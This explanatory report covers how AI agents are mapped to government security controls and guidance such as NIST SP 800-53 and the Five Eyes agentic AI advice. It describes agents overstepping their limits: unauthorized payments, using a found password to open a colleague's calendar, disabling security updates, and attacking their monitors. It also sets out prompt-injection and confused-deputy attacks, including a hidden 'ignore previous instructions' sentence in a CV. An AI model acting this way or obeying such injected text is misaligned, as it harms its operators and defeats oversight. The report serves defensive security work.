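# Mapping Agentic AI Systems to Government Security Guidance and Risk Frameworks

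## What are AI agents, security controls and mappings?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools, with limited human intervention. A chatbot can suggest a time for a meeting, while an agent can find the free hour, book the room and send the invitations. To do that, the agent needs access to calendars and mail, and larger organisations already have security rules about who and what may have such access. Governments wrote many of those rules for ordinary computer systems and have only recently begun to publish guidance on agents. Anyone who wants to run an agent under the rules therefore has to work out which rules apply to which parts of it. A mapping records these matches, usually in a table.

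### The parts of an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the "Five Eyes" security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, describes AI agents as systems built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The LLM is connected to external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. Tools are programs the agent can run, such as a mail client or a payment system. External data sources include web pages and company files. Memory keeps information from one step or task to the next, and planning workflows break a goal into steps. Some agents also create sub-agents and assign them parts of the task.

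The agencies list an agent's permissions separately from its tools. The difference matters for security because two agents can use the same calendar program while one can open only a single person's calendar and the other can open everyone's.

A language model on its own only produces text. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), an agent consists of at least a generative AI model and "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats. In multi-agent systems, a coordinating agent typically sends subtasks to specialised agents that share a short-term memory. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*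 (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) presents this as the standard multi-agent design.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose an employee types, "Find an hour next week to meet the supplier who wrote yesterday, and invite them." The scaffolding joins this request to the developer's standing instructions and sends both to the model as one prompt. The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox. The scaffolding runs the search with a credential, a digital key that opens the employee's mail. This is the first time the agent uses a permission.

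The mail tool returns the supplier's message, and the scaffolding adds it to the prompt. This text is untrusted because somebody outside the organisation wrote it, and anybody who knows the employee's address could have sent something similar. The model now processes it together with the employee's request and the developer's instructions. It next requests the employee's free hours, which takes a second permission, and then sends the invitation. Sending needs a stronger permission than reading because the message leaves the organisation and cannot be recalled. The agent may also store a note in memory, such as the supplier's preference for Tuesdays. Because the note comes from the email, any harmful text in the email can return weeks later in a different task.

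Email is one of several ways for outside text to enter an agent's prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that web searches also add such text, and that a tool can return arbitrary instructions to the model along with its results. Agents also choose tools more often when their short descriptions are persuasive.

### How an agent goes wrong

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in an agent's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has influenced a system they never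 had access to. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and the supplier's email in the example above could contain a similar sentence.

The weakness comes from the way language models work. SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send commands and data to the database separately, and the attack is now rare on websites. An LLM receives instructions and data together as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, with no built-in distinction between the two. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions, mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks. David C expects these methods to make attacks harder but doubts they will ever stop attacks altogether, and so advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what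 the system can do.

That advice depends on trust boundaries, the lines in a system's design where information or requests pass between parts that the organisation trusts to different degrees and so needs to check. There is one where the supplier's message passes from the mail tool into the prompt, and another where the model's output becomes a tool call. The second is more useful, because ordinary software can check there whether the agent may open this calendar or send this message, whatever the prompt contained. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and they name user inputs, tool calls, data pre-processing and the running of the model itself.

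A confused deputy is a trusted program that misuses its authority because someone with less authority tricked it. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a purchasing agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent doing its work, which delays discovery. Programmers can fix the classical kind of confused deputy, but David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so the designer has to plan for when it is tricked.

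Least privilege, the principle that each person or program gets only the access its task requires, limits the damage an injected instruction can do. A calendar bot breaks this principle if it can open all meeting data when its job concerns only the person who asked. Narrower permissions would not stop an injected instruction from reaching the bot, but they would keep it from opening the rest of the company's meetings. David C reports a stricter rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this rule, the meeting agent would lose access to the employee's mailbox and calendar as soon as it had processed the supplier's email. It could not finish the job unless the employee approved the remaining steps. A good part of the argument over agent security is about how much of that inconvenience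 people will accept.

An agent can also do harm when nobody attacks it. NIST lists uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objective among the new risks of agents. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as long as possible, which might turn off security updates because they require a restart. A list of safeguards against attackers would not cover this case.

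### Controls, catalogues, frameworks, profiles and overlays

A control is a safeguard that an organisation must or should have. The main American collection of controls is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53. In it, NIST distinguishes controls from requirements. A requirement is an obligation or a need for protection, and it may come from a law, a policy or an organisation's own risk assessment. The organisation selects controls to satisfy its requirements.

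SP 800-53 is a numbered catalogue of controls from which organisations choose. It sorts the controls into 20 families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and AU for audit and accountability. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. Under AU-4, for example, an organisation sets aside enough storage for its audit records and specifies how long it has to keep them, so two organisations can both have AU-4 in place and keep very different records. Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* supplies three starting selections for security, for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and another for privacy.

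A control overlay goes a step further and adjusts the selection for one kind of system. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Control Overlay Overview*, the people who share a technology or an industry can use an overlay to add controls to a baseline, change or remove them, fill in the blanks and explain what a control means in their setting. Overlays for AI are in preparation, and two of the use cases in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* concern agents, one working alone and several working together. (An executive order of 29 September 2026 obliges US agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", hence the title.)

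An outline that NIST (2026) circulated in January shows what an entry might look like. It covers predictive AI (models that forecast outcomes such as machine failures or the success of job candidates), and one of its sample entries is control AC-6, Least Privilege. NIST leaves the control's wording unchanged but adds a discussion that applies it to a longer list of rights holders. The organisation identifies the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines (the automated processes that carry data to and from a model).

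A risk framework organises how an institution governs and manages risks without prescribing specific safeguards. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is the American example for AI. It discusses what makes an AI system "secure and resilient" and places security assessment under a function called Measure, as NIST notes in its request for information on agents. An organisation that follows it has a reason to assess its meeting agent but still has to decide which permissions the agent should hold.

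A profile is a version of a framework for one technology, sector or organisation. NIST's Generative AI Profile applies the AI Risk Management Framework to models that produce text, images and other content. Profiles and overlays both adapt a general document to a particular case, but an overlay specifies named controls that an assessor can test one at a time.

### What a mapping is

NIST's *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) defines a mapping as an indication that one concept is related to another. The concepts can be controls, requirements, technologies, roles or skills. Many people call a mapping a "crosswalk", but NIST uses "concept crosswalk" only for a mapping that records that a relationship exists, not what kind it is.

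Such a bare mapping is less useful than it seems. Scarfone et al. give the example of a standard whose "Identity Governance" control someone has mapped to AC-2, Account Management, in SP 800-53. A reader cannot tell from the mapping alone whether the two controls are equivalent, one helps to achieve the other, or they merely overlap, and so still has to study both documents.

A mapping for an agent becomes more informative when each row also names the mechanism that is supposed to meet the requirement and the evidence that it does. For the calendar part of the meeting agent, a row could look like this:

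| Agent component | Requirement | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar tool, with the credential the agent uses for it | SP 800-53 control AC-6, Least Privilege | A short-lived credential opens only the calendar of the employee who made the request; a separate service checks every call | The credential's settings; the log of a test in which the agent requested a colleague's calendar and the service refused |

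The second column holds a catalogue control, which mappings often loosely call a "requirement". AC-6 is an old control, but it still fits an agent. Its text, as given in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which include the meeting agent. A careful mapper also records the catalogue's release, because the catalogue changes. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 in August 2025, mostly to improve the security of software updates and patches.

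The mechanism in the third column follows the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who recommend credentials that expire when the job ends and a fresh authorization check for each request. The fourth column goes beyond the designer's intentions and lists evidence that an outsider can inspect. The value of that evidence depends on other safeguards. The same agencies advise organisations to keep human-readable logs of tool use and to deny agents write access to them, since an agent that can edit its own log can tamper with the evidence against it.

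Some published mappings leave out evidence. Scarfone and her co-authors reprint part of a NIST table on zero trust, an approach to security in which a system verifies each request wherever it comes from. The table lists each component, its function, the related SP 800-53 control and an explanation of the relationship, but has no column for evidence.

### Who makes mappings, and what for

Agencies make mappings to connect their documents with those published by others. NIST maps SP 800-53 to international standards and expects to improve the catalogue by using gaps that mappings reveal. It also runs a public programme through which outside experts can submit mappings between NIST publications and other documents.

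Vendors have a more commercial interest in mappings, since a customer who must satisfy a standard will want to know how far a product helps. Scarfone and colleagues mention a software company that maps its recommended settings to the parts of a NIST demonstration system, and a maker of encryption software that maps its test results to a federal standard. Buyers and security officers read these mappings and may also draw up their own, for example to find out how much of a second standard they already meet by following the first.

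Researchers tend to use mappings for analysis. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* lists the attack techniques that least privilege protects against, including the theft of login credentials from an operating system. Lazer and colleagues describe how Oesch and colleagues matched agents that defend computer networks to six NIST functions, from Govern to Recover. Oesch and colleagues used the result to argue for a design in which each agent handles a single function or part of one, because an agent with fewer possible actions is easier to train.

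A mapping relates texts and designs, and anyone who understands both can write one. It does not authorize or certify a system, because those decisions belong to people entitled to make them. In the process NIST describes for federal systems, an organisation selects controls, implements them and assesses whether they are effective before the system is authorized.

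## Which government documents apply to AI agents, and how binding are they?

A US federal agency must select controls from SP 800-53 to run a meeting agent. A private company does not have to use the catalogue unless a contract or regulator requires it. Most of the other government documents cited for agents are advice, and some are still drafts. A mapping can obscure this difference because a row that cites a legal duty looks just like a row that cites a discussion paper.

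### The catalogue federal agencies must use

NIST files its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, under the E-Government Act and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which make agencies responsible for securing their information and systems. FIPS 200, a mandatory federal standard from 2006, connects the catalogue to those laws by requiring agencies to meet minimum security requirements with controls selected from SP 800-53. National security systems follow separate rules.

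The catalogue also applies to some companies. According to an unsigned web guide, *nist 800 53 security controls*, contractors that operate federal systems usually take on the controls through their contracts, and cloud providers through FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorizing cloud services. Defence contractors typically follow SP 800-171, a separate publication that NIST derived from the catalogue.

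These rules predate AI agents but still apply to them, because an agent with access to a federal mailbox runs as part of a federal system. However, agencies have little guidance on what each control means for an agent. NIST issued Release 5.2.0, the current version, in response to an executive order on national cybersecurity and left the baselines unchanged. An agency that runs an agent on a moderate-impact system therefore starts with the same controls as it would for a moderate-impact payroll database.

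### The overlay project

NIST is preparing control overlays to close that gap. The idea grew out of a workshop on its Cyber AI Profile, and NIST released a concept paper for comment in August 2025. In the announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST promised "implementation-focused guidelines" that would build on existing frameworks.

The plan covers five uses of AI: adapting and using a generative assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single agent, running several agents together, and developing AI systems. NIST intends to combine SP 800-53 controls with its newer AI publications, including a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and a guide to secure development of generative models.

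So far only the predictive use case has reached the outline stage. NIST circulated that outline on 8 January 2026, a few days before a workshop, and took comments until 13 February to prepare for a first public draft. When NIST last updated the project page, on 20 October 2026, it had posted no overlay or outline for either agent use case. Anyone who maps an agent to SP 800-53 today therefore has to interpret the controls without an overlay, and two careful mappers may well interpret the same control differently.

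The overlays will also be limited to protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. If an agent ranks job candidates unfairly without leaking or corrupting any data, the problem fits better under the AI Risk Management Framework.

The October update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) because of Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the term "super intelligence" (SI) applies to correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing US law. Agencies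 do not have to change earlier regulations or contracts.

The order therefore doesn't change the scope of any document in this field, but it does make the documents harder to find and compare. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which issued the January 2026 request for information on agents, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so a mapping that covers documents from before and after the change has to recognise both names. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* raises the possibility that federal terms will drift away from those in international standards, state laws and company compliance programmes. The scope could still change, because Trump gave the White House science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which Congress would have to enact.

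### NIST's voluntary frameworks

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map means working out what a system is for, who it affects and what could go wrong, and is unrelated to the mappings in this report. The Generative AI Profile followed in July 2024 and applies the framework to twelve risks that generative models create or make worse, from invented facts to security weaknesses such as prompt injection. Both documents are voluntary.

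The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, from February 2024, is broader. It describes results that any organisation should want from its cybersecurity programme, such as properly managed access permissions, and groups them under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The framework is voluntary for companies, but a presidential order has required federal agencies to use it since 2017.

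On 16 December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft, IR 8596, that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes the draft's three areas of attention as securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. In the core tables, NIST discusses what AI changes in these areas for each subcategory of the framework and proposes a priority from 1 to 3. This is close to a mapping, but it relates outcomes to broad areas of concern rather than to the parts of a particular system.

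NIST's draft profile covers agents only as one type of AI among many. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, NIST deliberately left "AI" undefined and used "AI systems" for anything with AI capabilities, including agentic systems, chatbots and recommendation engines. The profile is non-binding and replaces no existing framework. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to issue an initial public draft next. Since priorities and wording can change between drafts, a mapping that relies on the profile should record which version it used.

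### What NIST has asked about agents

NIST's first step specifically on agents was a request for information dated 8 January 2026, in which CAISI invited public comment on five topics: threats to agents, security practices, assessment methods, ways to limit and monitor agents in use, and further policy and research needs. In *Securing AI Agent Systems* (2026), Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted more than 80 substantive replies. Their list of contributors includes Google, Amazon, JPMorgan Chase, trade associations and university researchers.

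NIST then summarized the replies in AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats, that worries about these threats hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. These are the commenters' opinions, which NIST did not test, and they are not official recommendations. Because of its number, AI 800-5 is easy to mistake for a document like SP 800-53 when both appear in a table, and a mapping that cites it as a NIST requirement is wrong.

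Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters most often wanted to extend the existing documents, with profiles or overlays for agents, rather than create a separate regime. Amazon, Microsoft, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and several industry groups took this view. Cybersecurity Dive reported that some groups also asked NIST to map new guidance to its existing publications. Agreement among so many competitors carries some weight, but companies that have already paid to comply with the existing documents also have a financial interest in avoiding a second set. The trade associations among the commenters wanted any new guidance to be voluntary and non-prescriptive.

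Even those who want to extend existing guidance to AI agents see limits to doing so. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions of an incident in federal law and in NIST's incident guide, SP 800-61, do not fit cases where an authorized agent causes the harm. Several others argued that an organisation needs at least one layer of enforcement outside the model. Two of the policy groups cited research in which adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence, beat protections against prompt injection more than 90% of the time.

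### Identity for agents

In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds demonstration systems from commercial products, took up the narrower problem of how an organisation can tell which agent is acting, for whom, and with what authority. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to show how organisations could do this with existing identity standards. The candidates include OAuth, for giving a program limited access to an account, and SPIFFE, for issuing cryptographic identities to running software.

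The paper is a proposal and contains more questions than answers. One is how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions its task will take. The paper mentions managing calendars among the tasks the project might cover, so the meeting agent would fit. It excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first, because an organisation has much less control over them.

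In an August NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*, Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warned against the common shortcut of employees giving agents their own login details. They also doubted that asking a person to approve every step would help much, since people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them. This matters for mappings because many list human approval as the mechanism that meets a requirement.

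A second post followed on 27 October with ten design tenets. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses, which shaped the tenets. Under them, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions are recorded in a log it cannot change. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The project is due to end in a practice guide with worked examples from the NCCoE's laboratory. So far it has produced a draft concept paper and two blog posts, none of which is binding.

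### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the most complete government document on the security of agents in use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced it on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from five countries contributed, including both CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from the United States.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs for its job, as the purchasing agent did. Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only once, at start-up. In the agencies' example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer support system, and the agent keeps relying on approvals it obtained earlier. Behaviour risks concern what an agent does with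 access it rightly has. In one example, an agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs because an employee outside the privileged IT group added that request to the prompt.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents. For example, a small fault can make several agents pass the same unclear task back and forth until the system is overloaded, and some may then produce false results that others accept as true. Accountability risks arise when, for example, a chain of agents has approved a wrong payment and nobody can tell which agent caused the mistake.

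The agencies mainly advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive process could be reduced or eliminated before automating it. But they begin by noting that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they later recommend that several agents agree and a person approves before any high-stakes action. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would have little use for that safeguard, so the agencies evidently expect some readers to go further than they advise.

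The agencies also recommend that organisations manage agents within their existing cybersecurity frameworks and align agent controls with documents such as NIST's guidance on zero trust. The companies that wrote to NIST agree. But the agencies note that the relevant standards are immature and that rules made for human staff do not always carry over to agents.

The guidance lists its recommendations as unnumbered bullet points, grouped by stage (design, development, deployment and operation). Someone making a mapping therefore cannot cite a recommendation by code, as they can cite AC-6, and has to quote it or give its heading.

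CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it published this document as guidance. The disclaimer describes the material as general, warns against treating it as legal advice, and rejects liability for any loss from relying on it.

### Incidents that the agent causes

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The Five Eyes guidance came out five months earlier, although Frances M. Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, calls the ten practices the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of agents. The October document covers incidents in which the agent is the source of the problem, whereas US law defines a cybersecurity incident as something that happens to a system or its information.

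The agencies call the new kind of event an "SI control incident". In such an incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or safeguards for limiting the task or keeping people in charge. Examples include making unauthorized payments, contacting outsiders and moving machinery. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

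This definition covers only uninstructed actions. If hidden text in a supplier's email makes the meeting agent forward the whole mailbox, the agencies count the action as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction, and the case is an ordinary security incident. If the agent finds a password in a file and uses it, without being prompted, to open a colleague's calendar, it has caused a control incident. A leaked calendar could result from either kind of incident, so investigators would need records of the agent's inputs to tell which had occurred.

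The ten practices run from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting. Operators should design their safeguards assuming that agents will often find and exploit weak points. They should monitor the model, the surrounding software, the host computer and the network, and test the monitors too, since a monitored agent's output could contain an attack on the monitor. After an incident, they should preserve the evidence, shut down the affected agents, and restart only after checking that the containment works. The agencies cite the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 throughout, so the document includes its own official mapping to that framework.

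The voluntary SI incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are meant for a small audience. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying they are aimed at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk, non-public systems. The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents, but they are not mainly written for an ordinary company using a calendar bot.

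In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects to that focus. The article counts about 30 reports of unauthorized actions by agents that four AI laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. None of the organisations harmed was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The executive also points out that the monitoring layers omit identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent uses. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the omission is a real gap for anyone who applies the practices to agents already in use. The identity project at the NCCoE addresses that layer.

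NIST presented the practices as progress on the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. MeriTalk reports that NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61, perhaps in two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and the other for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. That would partly address the complaint from Anthropic and Microsoft. NIST has set no deadlines for the revision.

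### Singapore and Europe

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, before the Five Eyes agencies published their guidance. The framework is voluntary, like most of the American documents, but it covers more than security. It recommends that organisations choose suitable tasks and limit an agent's tools and data beforehand, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls, and make sure users understand their own responsibilities. A mapping to it would include rows about staff and customers that a mapping to SP 800-53 might lack.

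The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body with members from industry and government, published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general. It grew out of a voluntary UK government code of practice. Its requirements are numbered and distinguish what an organisation "shall" do from what it "should" do, so they are easier to map and assess than the Five Eyes bullet points. A European standard is not binding by itself, but a law, a public buyer or a private contract can make it compulsory.

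### How voluntary guidance gains force

NIST's voluntary documents can also become binding in practice. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect. Courts may use a NIST standard to define reasonable care in a negligence case, federal buyers may write it into their requirements, and insurers may ask about it before setting a price. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that the firm whose design becomes the standard gains a lasting advantage over rivals, who must then build to it.

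Lawyers make similar forecasts about particular documents. The article on Mondaq expects regulators and plaintiffs to use the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark, even though it is a draft. Green expects the definitions in the October practices to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. These are predictions, and law firms earn money from clients who worry about such risks, but the mechanism is plausible. It also gives companies a reason to keep mappings to documents they have no present duty to follow.

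The table lists the documents by issuer, with their status and force.

| Document | Issuer | Status | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, Release 5.2.0 | NIST | Final, August 2025 | Mandatory for US federal systems other than national security systems; reaches some companies through contracts and FedRAMP |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Published January 2023 | Voluntary |
| Generative AI Profile | NIST | Published July 2024 | Voluntary |
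| Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | NIST | Published February 2024 | Voluntary for companies; federal agencies are under a 2017 presidential order to use it |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | None |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI (COSIS, formerly COSAiS) | NIST | Concept paper, August 2025; outline for predictive AI, January 2026; nothing yet for agents | None yet |
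| Concept paper on agent identity | NCCoE at NIST | Draft, February 2026; practice guide planned | None |
| AI 800-5 | NIST | Published 2026 | None; it summarises public comments |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Six agencies of the Five Eyes countries | Published May 2026 | Advice |
| Key practices for incidents in training and evaluation | NIST, NSA and CISA | Published October 2026 | Voluntary |
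| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Published January 2026 | Voluntary |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Published European standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory |

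## How is a mapping made, step by step?

Once an organisation knows which documents apply to its agent, somebody has to compare each item in them with the agent's design. Scarfone and colleagues set out NIST's method for relating one document to another, but because it starts from two texts, it gives little help with breaking an agent down into its parts. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a procedure for doing that. It starts from one planned use of an agent and derives what the organisation must test, restrict and record. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a fictional bank and have not yet tested whether it leads to better decisions. A mapper can use the two methods together.

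### Purpose, boundary and inventory

People often "map A to B" without writing down why, so readers have to guess what a row means. Scarfone and her co-authors recommend recording who will use the mapping, why they need it, what types of items it relates, its direction and how complete it will be. One sentence can cover most of this, for example: "Assessors need to know which SP 800-53 controls apply to each part of the meeting agent, and which mechanism should meet them."

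The level of detail also depends on the mapping's purpose. Someone could map the meeting agent to the 20 control families of SP 800-53 in an afternoon, but would learn little, because almost every system has something to do with access control. Mapping it to every control and every enhancement (an optional addition that strengthens a control) could take far more time than the result justifies. NIST advises recording only the strongest direct relations. That keeps the table readable, but if a control has no row, an assessor can't tell whether the mapper rejected it or never considered it.

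The mapper next sets the system's boundary. Cuneo and colleagues include the workflow, the users and other people affected, the agents, models, tools and data, the outside services these depend on, and the authority the agent would receive. They note that the same language model can run a read-only assistant or an agent that changes records, so assessing the model alone cannot justify either. For the meeting agent, the mapper has to decide whether the company's mail server is inside the boundary. If another team runs the server, the mapper records it as a dependency, along with anything the agent relies on it to do, such as filtering spam.

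The mapper lists the components, data flows and privileges inside the boundary. Following one request from start to finish helps, because a plain list of components such as "mail tool" and "memory" would miss the flow of outside text from the mail tool into memory.

### Choosing a version and interpreting the text

The mapper then records which documents the mapping uses and why. The procedure by Cuneo and colleagues uses an obligation record that separates laws, regulations, contracts, professional duties, company policies and strategic commitments, and gives each entry a source, an owner and a status. This lets readers tell a legal duty from a discussion paper.

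The framework's version also matters. According to NIST, Release 5.2.0 of SP 800-53 added one new control, SA-24, and two enhancements, and changed the explanatory text of several others. A mapping to the 2020 text therefore has no row for SA-24. Identifiers can also be wrong from the start. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a coding agent, includes a crosswalk to seventeen frameworks. It marks its control numbers for one of them, ISO/IEC 27001, as unverified because the standard is behind a paywall and only second-hand summaries were available. Users of the crosswalk therefore know which rows to check first.

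Interpretation is the hardest step. Control AC-3, Access Enforcement, requires a system to enforce approved authorizations. For an employee with a login, this is fairly clear. But suppose an employee is allowed to open her manager's calendar because she covers for him when he is away. The meeting agent opens it while looking for a free hour with the supplier. This access is allowed if the agent inherits her authorizations, but the system should have blocked it under AC-3 if the agent has its own, narrower authorization. The control's text doesn't settle which authorizations apply, and NIST has published no overlay for agents that would, so the mapper has to choose an interpretation and write it down.

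Cuneo and colleagues make the choice more concrete by asking what the organisation must demonstrate before it relies on the agent, what it must restrict while the agent runs, and what evidence it must keep. A mapper who chooses the narrower reading of AC-3 would need a test with the manager's calendar, a check on every calendar request and a log of refusals. A mapper who lets the agent inherit the employee's access would need none of these for that calendar.

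### Stating the relation

NIST has several predefined styles for recording how two items are related. The simplest is the concept crosswalk, which records only that a relation exists. A crosswalk could pair the meeting agent's memory with SI-12, Information Management and Retention, a control in the System and Information Integrity (SI) family. Crosswalks suit mappers with little time, and they can serve as the first draft of a more detailed mapping.

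A supportive mapping records how one item helps to achieve another. The mapper can also give a more specific property:

- **Example of**: the item is one way to achieve the other, and there are alternatives. A credential that expires when the meeting is booked supports AC-6, Least Privilege, in this way.
- **Integral to**: the other item cannot be achieved without this one. Some check on tool calls is integral to AC-3, because without one the system enforces nothing.
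- **Precedes**: the item has to come first but is not part of the other. An identity of the agent's own precedes AU-3, Content of Audit Records, because a log cannot name an agent that shares its user's account.

Two items can also be identical, equivalent or contrary. An instruction to keep a server running without interruption is contrary to SI-2, Flaw Remediation, if security updates need a restart. The supportive style suits mappings from an agent's mechanisms to controls because mechanisms and controls are different kinds of things.

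Set-theory mapping works better for two lists of the same kind, such as a company's rules for agents and the controls in SP 800-53. It treats each item as a set of content and compares the sets. The table relates five possible company rules to AC-6, the least-privilege control.

| Relation to AC-6 | Company rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Users, and agents acting for them, get only the access their assigned tasks require | The meaning is the same |
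| Subset | The meeting agent may open only the calendar of the employee who made the request | AC-6 includes this case and many others |
| Superset | Users and agents get only the access their tasks require, and a person approves every payment | The rule includes all of AC-6 and adds approvals |
| Intersects | The meeting agent gets only the tools it needs, and labels outside text as untrusted | AC-6 covers the tools but not the labels, and it applies to more than this agent |
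| No relationship | Invitations state that an AI agent wrote them | The rule concerns disclosure, not access |

These answers are based on comparing meanings, which NIST calls the semantic rationale. A mapper can instead compare the wording (syntactic) or the results of carrying out the two items (functional). The choice can change the answer, so a relation is incomplete without its rationale. In an example by Scarfone and colleagues, two NIST outcomes are worded almost the same, but one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". Their wording intersects, but their meanings are equal if the two documents use those words for the same people.

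NIST provides rules for converting most set-theory relations into supportive ones. Under these rules, "subset of" becomes "supports (integral to)", so the table's rule about the employee's calendar becomes integral to AC-6. That is reasonable for a company that runs the meeting agent but false for one that doesn't, so NIST advises checking the context before converting. "Intersects" has no automatic conversion because it doesn't specify what the overlap is.

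Scarfone and her co-authors acknowledge that none of their styles can map the components of a particular technology to known threats and countermeasures. Anyone who wants a table linking an agent's memory to the attacks on it, and those attacks to controls, has to design a custom style or break each row into relations that NIST has defined.

Readers can infer too much from even a careful mapping. NIST offers tables that relate SP 800-53 to its Cybersecurity Framework, its Privacy Framework and ISO/IEC 27001, but warns readers, "Do not assume equivalency based solely on relationship tables". It adds that the relationships are not always one-to-one and that the analysis can be subjective. A company with an ISO 27001 certificate therefore can't conclude from the table that it meets the related NIST controls.

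### Reasons, evidence and unmatched items

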